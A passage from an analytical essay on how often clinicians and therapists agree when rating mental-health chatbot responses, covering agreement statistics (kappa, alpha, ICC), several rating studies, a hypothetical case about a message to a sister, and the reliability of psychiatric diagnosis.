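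Paying 30 raters $60 an hour to spend five minutes each would cost $150 per version. That is cheap for a few instructive cases, but doing it for all of PsyCoPref's training pairs would cost more than $5 million. A sensible compromise is to use five raters throughout and add 25 where they disagree.

The raters should work alone, see the responses in random order, and be able to record a tie as either "both good" or "both bad". Suppose five of the ten practitioners choose A, three choose B and two say that both are good. If each tie counts as half a win for each response, the result is still six to four, but the developer now knows that two of the ten had no objection to either response. The developer should leave "both bad" verdicts out of the formula and ask for a better response instead.

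Reasons should come after the choice, so that having to justify it doesn't change it. One practitioner's record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Quarrel yesterday evening |
| Choice | B, by a little |
| Is either response unacceptable? | No |
| Main reason | She may regret this by the weekend |
| What the reason rests on | What usually follows such messages |
| What would change the choice | Earlier attempts to make peace |
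| A better response | Draft the message, and suggest waiting a day to send it |

The stated reason may not be the real one, but it is a prediction that research could check, unlike "Families should stay together".

Finally, raters should see several turns, because Response B takes a little of the woman's time and helps her only if the model makes good use of her answer. The developer could write out a few continuations of each response. In one, the woman explains what happened and repeats her request, and the model writes a better message than it could have written at the start. This might change the mind of a practitioner who had rejected B for withholding help. In another, the model responds to her explanation with three more questions, and a practitioner who had liked B might now reject it. Scripted users are imperfect substitutes for real ones, as Anthropic's guidance warns, so at least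 one script should show the conversation going badly. For example, the woman might read the question, decide that the chatbot is taking her sister's side, and close the window without the message she asked for.

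## How often practitioners agree about model responses

Researchers usually have two to six practitioners judge the same response, and they report how often those practitioners agree as evidence that the labels are reliable. Published figures range from about 90% agreement to barely better than chance. Practitioners do disagree, but much of this range comes from which responses the researchers selected and how they calculated agreement.

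### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which two raters gave the same answer, and some of that agreement can happen by chance. Suppose two clinicians each mark the same 100 responses as desirable or undesirable, and they agree on 74. Two people who answered at random without reading the responses, each saying "desirable" 80% of the time, would agree on 68% on average, because both would say "desirable" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and "undesirable" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

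Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. For the two clinicians, it is (0.74 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68), or about 0.19. If each had called half the responses desirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.48.

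The difference matters to a developer who wants to find the bad responses. If two clinicians each call 20 of 100 responses undesirable and agree on only 7 of those, a response that one rejects has a 35% chance of being rejected by the other. If each calls 50 undesirable and they agree on 37, the chance is 74%.

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response in a sensitive conversation was desirable, and it called this reliability "fair". The company didn't publish how often the clinicians gave each answer, and kappa depends heavily on that:

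| Share of responses each clinician calls desirable | Kappa if they agree on 71% | Kappa if they agree on 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 85% | -0.14 | 0.10 |

OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with both moderate agreement and none. It is hard to guess which row applies. Scores on OpenAI's automated tests changed enormously between versions of GPT-5, so the share of responses that clinicians call desirable could also vary a lot between models.

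### Measures for scales and larger groups

Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two clinicians who each called 80% of the responses desirable disagreed on 26 of them, and by chance they would have disagreed on about 32. Alpha is therefore 1 - 26/32, or 0.19, the same as kappa here. But alpha also works when each rater has judged only some of the responses, and researchers can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 lowers alpha much less than a 1 against a 5. By the usual standard, which Jafari and colleagues cite, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and one below 0.67 is too low to draw conclusions from the data.

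The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or error. Its several versions can give very different results. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three responses 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague scores them 1, 2 and 3. A consistency ICC ignores the constant gap between the two raters and equals 1, while an absolute-agreement ICC counts the gap as disagreement and equals 0.33. Only the order of the scores matters for preference data, and these two psychiatrists would pick the same winner from any two of the responses.

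Real ratings show similar gaps between consistency and absolute agreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared models' ratings with human experts' ratings. For empathy and helpfulness, the consistency ICCs were between 0.73 and 0.91, while the absolute-agreement ICCs were between 0.29 and 0.74.

Researchers can also calculate an ICC for a single rater or for the average of several. Across all the qualities that Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists rated, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of the three. The second figure follows from the first by the formula used earlier for therapists' results: 3 × 0.269/(1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. It is higher because averaging cancels some of the psychiatrists' differences, not because they agree more closely, so reporting only the higher figure makes a dataset's raters look more alike than they are.

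Kappa, alpha and the ICC can all be misleading when the responses hardly differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored, day by day, how far several models recognised a growing delusion. Four of the models started at the lowest stage and never moved past it. Alpha for those models was negative, even though the raters agreed more about them than about any others. Because the scores were nearly identical throughout, the disagreement expected by chance was almost zero, and a few stray ratings were enough to exceed it.

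### Choosing between two responses

The two psychotherapists who checked 200 pairs from PsyCoPref preferred the same response in 174 (87%), according to Zhang and colleagues. One agreed with the dataset's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, so both agreed with it on 164 pairs and both disagreed with it on 10. If their disagreements with the labels were unrelated, they would have overlapped on only two or three pairs, so most of those 10 labels are probably wrong by the therapists' standard.

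Kappa for the two therapists depends on how one codes their choices, and two codings are valid. Coding each choice as left or right measures how well the therapists agree about which response is better. If the better response appeared on the left half the time, chance agreement under this coding is 50% and kappa is 0.74. Coding each choice as matching the label or not measures how well they agree about which labels are mistaken, and it raises chance agreement to 79% and lowers kappa to 0.37.

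All 200 pairs had survived the filter that removed close calls, about three-quarters of the possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an idea of how much such a filter can matter. Suppose two raters choose independently, each with the probability that the formula predicts:

| Gap between the two responses' reward scores | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 79% |
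| 3 | 91% |

A researcher could move agreement between the same raters from 50% to above 90% by choosing which pairs to keep. The gaps here are in reward scores, not in the points that GPT-4o awarded. If the two therapists had agreed on 60% of the pairs that the filter removed, their agreement on all possible pairs would have been about 67%. If they had agreed on only 50% of the removed pairs, as expected by chance, it would have been 59%. In a dataset made up only of cases like the sister's, kappa would be about 0.04, however carefully the practitioners chose.

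The 87% figure doesn't estimate how often two therapists would agree about what a chatbot should say to users, because users don't filter their requests.

Agreement also rises when researchers deliberately make one of the two responses worse. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The intended winner in each pair was the counsellor's original reply from a published or simulated case. A model wrote the other reply, with instructions to include a subtle flaw, such as judging the client or failing to listen. Three licensed CBT practitioners chose between the replies in 200 pairs, with no ties allowed, and picked the intended winner in 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs.

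All three practitioners chose the same reply in 84% of the pairs, and the majority backed the intended winner in 96%. These figures imply that any two practitioners agreed on 89% of the pairs on average, and that on 8 pairs all three preferred the reply that was supposed to be flawed. Perhaps the flaw didn't come through in those cases, or the original counsellor's reply was poor. The result reflects well on practitioners, because Zhou and colleagues wanted flaws that only an expert would notice and had thrown out the crudest ones. But spotting a hidden flaw is different from choosing between two sincere attempts to help, as in the sister case, where nobody sabotaged either response.

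Agreement was far lower in a study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. Six licensed clinicians compared a small model's replies to 100 questions with those of a version trained for therapy. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous comparisons. Fleiss' kappa was 0.184 on which reply was safer and 0.048 on which was better overall.

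The clinicians could also call the replies equally good or bad, which recorded their opinions more accurately but probably lowered these figures. If one clinician slightly prefers the trained model's reply and another calls it a tie, kappa counts that as a full disagreement, as if the second clinician had strongly preferred the other reply.

Kappa also falls when one answer dominates, as it did for the two clinicians who called 80% of responses desirable, so some researchers also report Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but when there are two possible answers it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 - q), where q is the share of responses given one of the answers, averaged across raters. For the two clinicians, chance agreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, and AC1 is (0.74 - 0.32)/(1 - 0.32), or 0.62, compared with a kappa of 0.19 for the same 74 agreements.

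Whether AC1 or kappa is more useful depends on the purpose. AC1 reflects agreement on the dominant answer, which is useful to a developer who wants to know whether clinicians generally prefer a new model. Developers who train on individual choices also need to know whether clinicians agree about the exceptions, and a low kappa suggests that they don't.

In the UCLA study, a dominant answer can't be the whole explanation, because the clinicians' majority preferred the trained model on only about 64 of the 91 questions where the vote wasn't tied. A model judge chose the trained model on all 91, so it matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of them. The average clinician matched the majority of the other clinicians on 65.5%. A judge that always gave the same answer therefore predicted clinicians' preferences about as well as another clinician did. On safety, clinicians matched their colleagues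 80.0% of the time, while the model judge matched them 71.6% of the time. Clinicians seem to share some idea of what makes a reply safe, but they seem to agree much less about which reply is better overall.

### Rating responses one by one

For the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, ICCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality they were rating. The usual threshold for fair reliability is 0.40. These are absolute-agreement ICCs for a single rater, so they count a difference in strictness as disagreement. They are good evidence that one psychiatrist's score can't replace another's, but they don't show how often the three would have preferred the same response.

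Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) also used mostly five-point scales in *CounselBench*, but found much higher agreement. They recruited 100 practitioners through Upwork to judge four answers to each of 100 questions from a public counselling forum, with five practitioners per answer. Alpha was 0.82 for overall quality, 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for specificity, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity. For the three psychiatrists, alpha was only 0.147 across all qualities.

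One reason may be that the answers in CounselBench differed greatly in quality. On average, practitioners gave 4.29 out of 5 to answers from Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, and 2.60 to answers that human therapists had posted on the forum. Practitioners also saw the four answers to each question side by side, which encourages raters to use the scale as a ranking. The forum questions covered topics such as parenting and work, whereas the psychiatrists judged conversations about dangers such as suicide and psychosis. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

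Li and colleagues calculated alpha for each question and then averaged the results, which makes the comparison even harder. Each question has only four answers, so one very bad answer can produce a high alpha even if the raters disagree about the other three.

The history of VERA-MH, the rubric for suicide risk, suggests that changing the questions can raise agreement considerably. In an early phase, Belli and colleagues found that clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the part of the rubric. The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them so that each answer determines what comes next, and *VERA-MH* (2026) credits these changes with helping to improve agreement.

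*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on 90 simulated conversations. Six clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Alpha was 0.77. Of the 450 sets of three ratings, 336 were unanimous, 113 split two to one, and one had three different ratings.

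Bentley and colleagues also report how often the clinicians used each rating, which lets readers check the published alpha. Any two clinicians who rated the same item agreed 83% of the time. The four possible ratings made up about 34%, 31%, 24% and 12% of the total, so chance agreement would be about 28%. Correcting for chance gives roughly 0.765, in line with the published figure. The paper also reports 25% disagreement, meaning that the three ratings weren't unanimous on 25% of items. Pairs of clinicians disagreed 17% of the time. Both numbers are correct, but if one study reported the first measure and another reported the second, readers could easily mistake the gap for a real difference in agreement.

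In 63 of the 229 mismatches between two clinicians, one had chosen the best rating and the other the worst, "High Potential for Harm". This can happen because a single serious failing is enough for the worst rating under the rubric. If one clinician thinks a chatbot asked clearly enough about suicidal thoughts and the other doesn't, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They trained together, and the researchers gave them general feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits at one company may have inflated agreement. The 95% confidence interval for alpha, 0.71 to 0.82, doesn't account for this, because the researchers calculated it by resampling conversations, not clinicians. It indicates how much alpha might vary if the same six people rated other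 conversations, so agreement among six clinicians from elsewhere could fall outside it.

Choosing questions that are easy to agree on can also leave out harder judgments. Clinicians can readily agree on whether a chatbot gave the number of a crisis line. They find it harder to agree on whether giving it at that moment would help the user or put them off, so a rubric may omit that question. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for catching dangerous omissions. In the sister case, though, practitioners could agree almost perfectly that Response B contains a question and still split six to four over whether it should.

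### Which figures can be compared

The 89% for Zhou and colleagues and the 83% for Bentley and colleagues in this table are calculated from their published counts.

| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement | What may raise or lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (PsyCoPref) | 2 psychotherapists | Choose a response, 200 pairs | 87% with each other; 92% and 85% with the labels | Raised: no close pairs |
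| Zhou and colleagues (PRMB) | 3 CBT practitioners | Choose a reply, no ties, 200 pairs | 89% with each other; 86%, 92% and 94% with the labels | Raised: one reply deliberately flawed |
| UCLA study | 6 clinicians | Choose a reply or a tie, 100 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.184 for safety, 0.048 overall | Lowered: ties, one model often preferred |
| OpenAI | Number per response not published | Desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77% | Unknown without base rates |
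| Bentley and colleagues (VERA-MH) | 3 clinicians per conversation | Four ratings on five dimensions, 90 conversations | 83%; alpha 0.77 | Raised: joint training, one employer |
| Li and colleagues (CounselBench) | 5 practitioners per answer | Mostly five-point scales, 400 answers | Alpha 0.72 to 0.83 | Raised: very unequal answers, seen side by side |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Five-point scales, 360 responses | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 | Lowered: strictness counts as disagreement |

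The 87% for PsyCoPref and the 89% for PRMB are roughly comparable, since in both cases practitioners chose between two responses that were meant to differ clearly in quality. They suggest that practitioners agree on nearly nine in ten such pairs. The percentages for matching a label measure something different, because two raters who each match most labels can still depart from them on different pairs. OpenAI's percentages can't be compared with any of the others. The alphas of 0.82 and 0.77 aren't comparable either, because one comes from comparing four forum answers and the other from applying a safety checklist to long conversations.

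Comparisons within a study are safer, because the raters and the responses stay the same. The UCLA clinicians agreed more about safety than about overall preference, and this can't be due to differences in strictness or experience, because the same clinicians judged both. But alpha can still mislead when some ratings are rare. CounselBench's alpha was lowest for toxicity, but the three models' answers averaged between 1.36 and 1.78 on a scale where 1 is the least toxic. With so little toxicity to detect, alpha could be lower even if the practitioners were just as good at recognising it.

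Developers could prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing every individual rating, as Bentley and colleagues did, with names removed. Readers could then calculate whichever measure suits their question. Where privacy or commercial reasons rule this out, developers should at least report how many practitioners judged each response, how often they used each answer, including ties, and the agreement as both a percentage and a chance-corrected figure. If they report an ICC, they should state which version. Readers also need to know where the raters work and whether they were trained together or saw each other's ratings.

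If the developer removed any pairs before rating, practitioners should also judge a random sample of those pairs. For PsyCoPref, judging 200 extra pairs at five minutes each and $60 an hour would have cost $1,000 per therapist and replaced the guess of 60% with a measurement.

A dataset should also include some responses that the same practitioner rated twice, a few weeks apart. If practitioners change their own answers, some of the apparent disagreement between them is individual uncertainty. If all ten gave the same answers on the sister case a month later, the six-to-four split would reflect a real difference in how they see it. Bentley and colleagues tested the consistency of their model judges by running each one five times on the same conversations, and each judge's alpha across its own runs was between 0.92 and 0.98.

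## Why practitioners disagree

Ten practitioners split six to four over the sister case, but the split alone doesn't show why. Some may have read carelessly, and others may have imagined the woman differently. A developer needs to know the reason, because adding detail to the prompt can settle a disagreement about the facts, but not a disagreement about how far a model should defer to an adult's decision.

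### Five sources of disagreement

A rater slips when she judges the same pair differently on a second reading without any new information. She may have been tired, or the responses may seem so close to her that her choice is nearly random. Researchers can check for slips by showing her the pair again some weeks later. Agreement between raters can't replace this test, because it can be the same whether or not raters slip. Suppose every practitioner is undecided about the sister case and would choose A on 60% of readings. Two practitioners would agree 52% of the time, and each would repeat her own earlier choice 52% of the time. If instead 60% of practitioners would always choose A and 40% would always choose B, two picked at random would still agree 52% of the time, but each would always repeat her own choice.

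Slips can be common even among specialists. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Raters also differ in how strictly they use a scale. To test for this, a developer can subtract each rater's average from her scores, or have her choose between two responses instead of scoring them.

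*TherapyGym* (2026), a project on training therapy chatbots, prioritizes the order of scores over their exact values. Its researchers dropped two scales on which annotators agreed poorly. One was guided discovery, a therapist's use of questions to help a client reach her own conclusions. Dropping that scale makes the data cleaner, but Response B's question attempts something similar, so a developer who drops it may lose the quality that practitioners disagree about.

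A third source of disagreement is missing context. Practitioners who read only a few lines have to imagine the rest, and they may imagine different users. Giving everyone the same history would test whether they then agree more. HealthBench offers indirect evidence. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where medicine had no clear answer, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, perhaps because they could agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. Still, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

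In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured each rater's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between raters. Raters judged how similar two words were and how toxic online comments were. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, extra context reduced individual uncertainty by 21.4% in one task and 25.7% in the other. But when the researchers added context to every item, disagreement between raters rose slightly, possibly because they had more to disagree about.

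Practitioners who have read the same history may still disagree because they hold different beliefs about what works, or different values. Suppose a counsellor and a psychologist both think that a message the woman later regrets is ten times as bad as an unnecessary question. Both should prefer B if the question would prevent a regretted message in more than 10 cases out of 100. The counsellor expects it to prevent one in 20 cases out of 100 and chooses B, while the psychologist expects 5 and chooses A. They disagree about a fact, and a study could show whose estimate is closer.

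Suppose a chaplain also expects 20 in 100, but thinks it is serious to delay an adult who has asked for specific help. He considers a regretted message only three times as bad as an unnecessary question. He should prefer B only if the question helps in more than one case in three, so he chooses A. He and the counsellor disagree because they have different values, so no study of regret would resolve their disagreement.

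A developer can test whether raters disagree because of different beliefs by asking them for predictions like these, then asking them to choose again, with everyone assuming the same figure. If they still disagree, and each gives the same answers on a second reading, the most likely remaining explanation is that they hold different values.

### Testing the split over the sister

Suppose a developer puts the sister case to the same ten practitioners under five conditions. The results here are invented.

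| Condition | Prefer A | Prefer B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 6 | 4 | |
| A month later, nothing added | 6 | 4 | One switched to A and another to B |
| Scores from 1 to 5 in place of a choice | 6 | 4 | Two scored both responses low, but kept their order |
| Everyone reads that the woman has twice tried to make peace | 8 | 2 | Two had imagined a sudden quarrel |
| Everyone also assumes that 5 in 100 such women regret the message | 9 | 1 | One had expected 40 in 100 |

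The total stays the same on the second reading although two practitioners changed their minds, so the developer has to track each practitioner's answers. By the end, only one practitioner still prefers B. She thinks a model should never help to end a family tie without asking why, however few people regret ending one.

Real tests would be messier. A practitioner who has watched several clients regret such messages may be unable to choose as if only 5 in 100 clients regret them. Giving her more history can also change her predictions, so the effects of context and belief overlap.

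The nine practitioners agree about a woman who has twice tried to make peace, but they have not agreed about the original request. The developer still needs a default for users whose history the model doesn't know. If practitioners disagree because they lack context, that is some reason to prefer Response B, which asks for it.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues investigated whether practitioners disagree because of error or for a deeper reason. They wrote prompts about conditions such as depression, psychosis, addiction and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem says plainly that he is drinking far more than before, while another only hints at it by saying that his after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and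 Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

The three psychiatrists had all trained in the United States. Rater A treats children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience. Rater B treats adults and had thirteen years, and rater C treats both groups and had eight. They went through the scales and practised on examples together in a 90-minute calibration session. They then scored each response alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

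| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | -0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | -0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | -0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | -0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
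| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Across all eight factors, A averaged 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, so the differences were not random.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreements to three clinical outlooks, or settled views of what good help is. Practitioner A put safety first and began by asking of each response, "could this hurt someone?" Responses that avoided active harm generally passed. Practitioner B put engagement first and worried that a safe but cold response would make someone close the chat and not try again. Practitioner C put cultural context first and thought a response that suits one community might be completely wrong for another.

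The best evidence for this explanation comes from the boundaries factor, which covers whether a response makes the model's limits clear and recommends professional help when needed. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. An appropriate referral was enough for A. C gave the same score too consistently for slips to explain the gap.

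However, the statistics make A and C look more opposed over individual responses than they were. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave a 2 to 163, or 96%. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so one would expect C to give a 2 to about 157 of the 170 regardless of A's ratings.

Jafari and colleagues also take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gives three responses 4, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 2 and 3, they rank the responses identically, yet alpha based on squared differences between scores is -0.36. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, which means that, on average, the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together, though only weakly.

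The published averages and counts allow a rough estimate of how much differences in strictness lower the ICC. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages on boundaries is about 0.82, and the ICC counts all of it as disagreement. The variance of a single psychiatrist's scores is probably only 0.3 to 0.6. Leaving out the variance between averages would raise the ICC from 0.087 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.35, which is much better but still poor agreement.

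Asking practitioners to choose between two responses would remove the constant difference, but C's scores would be of little use for this. If a developer picked two of the 360 responses at random, C would have given both a 2 about 85% of the time. C may well have preferred one of them, but the scores don't record that.

Differences in strictness explain less of the disagreement about correctness. B and C gave almost the same average score and A's was only half a point higher, yet the ICC was 0.204, the same as for empathy. Correctness is supposed to measure fit with the evidence, so it would be odd if clinical outlooks divided psychiatrists as much over correctness as over empathy. Careless mistakes and different guesses about the user seem at least as likely to explain the disagreement. The responses may also have been too similar in quality for any measure of agreement to be high.

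### Which way the harm scales run

Jafari and colleagues describe the two harm scales inconsistently. In the rubric, 5 is the best score and means no foreseeable harm. But when they interpret C's ratings, they treat a higher score as more harm and conclude that C found the responses both more dangerous and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did.

The rubric is almost certainly right that 5 means the least harm. The psychiatrists could see it as they rated each response, and their averages on the harm scales ran from 3.94 to 4.78. If 5 meant the most harm, they would have considered the typical response from a leading model gravely dangerous. C therefore saw the least harm of the three, and B, who put engagement first, saw the most.

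This changes how to read C, supposedly the strictest rater. C averaged 3.27 on the six factors other than harm, compared with 3.70 for B and 4.14 for A, but was the most lenient on harm. These scores are compatible, because a response can be harmless and still be poor help. Yet the researchers had found a coherent outlook behind C's scores with two of the scales reversed. It is evidently easy to find a plausible explanation for a rater's scores, so the explanations of A's and B's scores also need caution.

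The claim that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most also needs a small correction, because psychosis may have been as divisive as suicide. The researchers measured how far the three scores for each response lay from their average. The mean distance was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. With only 36 responses in each category, a difference of 0.004 is too small to rank the first two. Seven of the ten most divisive responses did concern suicide or self-harm, although such prompts made up only a fifth of the total.

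The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022). But ADHD had the lowest score of the ten categories and suicide nearly the highest. If the researchers picked this comparison after seeing the scores, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, since the highest and lowest scores would differ somewhat by chance alone.

### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues are sceptical that more calibration, or adjudication of disputed scores, could resolve the disagreement. Their argument is roughly this:

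1. The psychiatrists understood the scales, because they had calibrated on them together.
2. They disagreed because each applied a coherent clinical outlook.
3. Each outlook is defensible, and no correct answer exists that could decide between them.
4. So calibration or adjudication could produce agreement only by making someone give up a defensible outlook.

Premise 1 is doubtful. Ninety minutes for eight scales is about eleven minutes per scale, including practice. The boundaries scale also has a flaw that could have produced much of the gap between A and C. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a referral when warranted. A response that sends the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C could give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, A could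 give it a 4 for the referral, and both could claim to be following the rubric. C was surprised by how few responses included the reminder, so the session evidently had not revealed this problem.

Practitioners might have agreed more if the scales had been narrower. The empathy scale in this study combined warmth with respect and the absence of stigma. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) divided empathy into four narrower dimensions, such as exploration and interpretation, and had trained psychology students rate them. The ICCs were all at least 0.60. The students weren't clinicians, so greater expertise is unlikely to explain their agreement. They also rated a different kind of material, which may have been easier to judge.

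Bentley and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample. Their clinicians, who had trained together, reached an alpha of 0.77 on suicide risk, one of the topics that divided the psychiatrists most. The VERA-MH rubric settles the question that divided A and C in advance by giving a middle rating, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", to a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI.

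Jafari and colleagues could reply that this is the false consensus they warn about. The clinicians agreed about whether a chatbot had followed the rules, which doesn't show that the rules are good. This reply has some merit, because the people who wrote the rubric had already chosen between A's standard and C's. But somebody has to choose, and a written rule at least lets outsiders see the choice and object to it.

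Premise 2 rests mainly on the interviews, which took place after the rating. People who have to explain a thousand scores will probably describe themselves as more consistent than they were. Each outlook also belonged to just one person, so the study cannot separate the effect of putting safety first from the effects of rater A's other traits, such as having the least experience and working partly on inpatient wards. Nobody rated a response twice, so it is unclear how large the raters' slips were, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

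A better test would be to identify psychiatrists' outlooks before they rate anything and recruit perhaps five with each outlook. If those who put safety first agree more with one another than with the rest, outlook explains some of the disagreement; otherwise, the differences are personal.

The interviews also suggest that missing context contributes to disagreement. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving a response, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with the same outlook could therefore disagree because they imagined different patients. Having the same patient in mind might also lead psychiatrists with different outlooks to agree.

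B supported premise 3 by saying "There's no blood test for a good response." Doctors don't diagnose depression by a blood test either, but trials can still show which treatments help. Researchers could also check much of each outlook. B believes that cold responses drive people away, and C believes that users need an explicit reminder because a chatbot can't know how isolated they are. A developer could give the reminder to some users and not to others, then compare how many in each group look for professional help.

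Even with the results, B and C might still disagree because their values differ. The reminder might stop one user from mistaking the chatbot for a professional but cause three others to leave the conversation. C might accept that tradeoff and B might not. "Clinical outlook" covers both what a practitioner predicts and which tradeoffs they would accept, so anyone who wants to know whether evidence could end a disagreement has to separate the two.

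The conclusion also treats changing one's mind as a loss. But a psychiatrist may learn something from hearing a colleague describe a patient with nobody else to talk to. Jafari and colleagues reasonably worry that long discussion makes people conform. A developer could check this by having the psychiatrists rate new responses alone several weeks later. If they had agreed only out of politeness, their scores should diverge again.

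The researchers did not try longer deliberation, so nobody knows how much these three psychiatrists would have converged. Chen and Zhang had people discuss disputed items and write guidelines from the discussion. On the most disputed tenth of items, this reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. Most of the disagreement remained, even on a harmless question like whether two words have similar meanings. Chen and Zhang also cite earlier work in which deliberation failed because the case lacked context, so a developer should probably supply the history before asking people to discuss a case.

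Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after calibrating on a shared rubric, and they say other panels need to repeat it. A and C clearly applied different standards on boundaries. For the other factors, the study can't show how much of the disagreement is principled, and a developer who treated all of it as principled would preserve some ordinary mistakes.

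### Psychiatrists and diagnosis

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Before the release of the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists the criteria for each disorder, researchers ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient. Jafari and colleagues report that kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, but according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, some diagnoses fell below 0.20.

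In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the diagnostic manual of the same name, the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller gives kappa values of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. Kappa was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, a level that *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes as "questionable".

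Jafari and colleagues reason that if clinicians struggle to agree about a patient they see in person, nobody should expect them to agree about an isolated piece of text. That prediction seems right, but the evidence counts against their pessimism about whether procedure can improve agreement, because agreement tends to be higher when clinicians ask fixed questions. *Navigating young minds* tested the Greek version of a structured interview for children and adolescents and reports inter-rater kappas for eight disorders, all between 0.73 and 0.84. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took a standardised interview twice, and kappa for major depression was 0.77.

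These studies used different patients and designs, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.77 overstates the effect of fixed questions alone. Fixed questions also don't always produce high agreement. In the same 60 people, kappa for social anxiety disorder was 0.29. Still, two psychiatrists may disagree about whether someone is depressed because only one of them asked about sleep, so a low kappa alone is weak evidence that they hold incompatible philosophies.

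### Validation

Some disagreements among practitioners are about what a word means. At a Harvard symposium reported in Harvard Gazette's *Is a chatbot therapist better than nothing?*, Elizabeth Lunbeck raised the complaint that chatbots are primed to agree with people, and mentioned a study in which ChatGPT said yes ten times as often as no. Matthew Nock asked what the comparison was, since as a therapist he says yes to his clients much more often than no and rarely tells them they are wrong. He said therapists train to validate a person's experience, and the evidence suggests that this helps. Lunbeck partly agreed, since Freud had wanted the analyst to be a mirror to the patient. But she thought it would be terrible for a chatbot to encourage someone's suicidal thoughts, and nothing Nock said suggests he would disagree.

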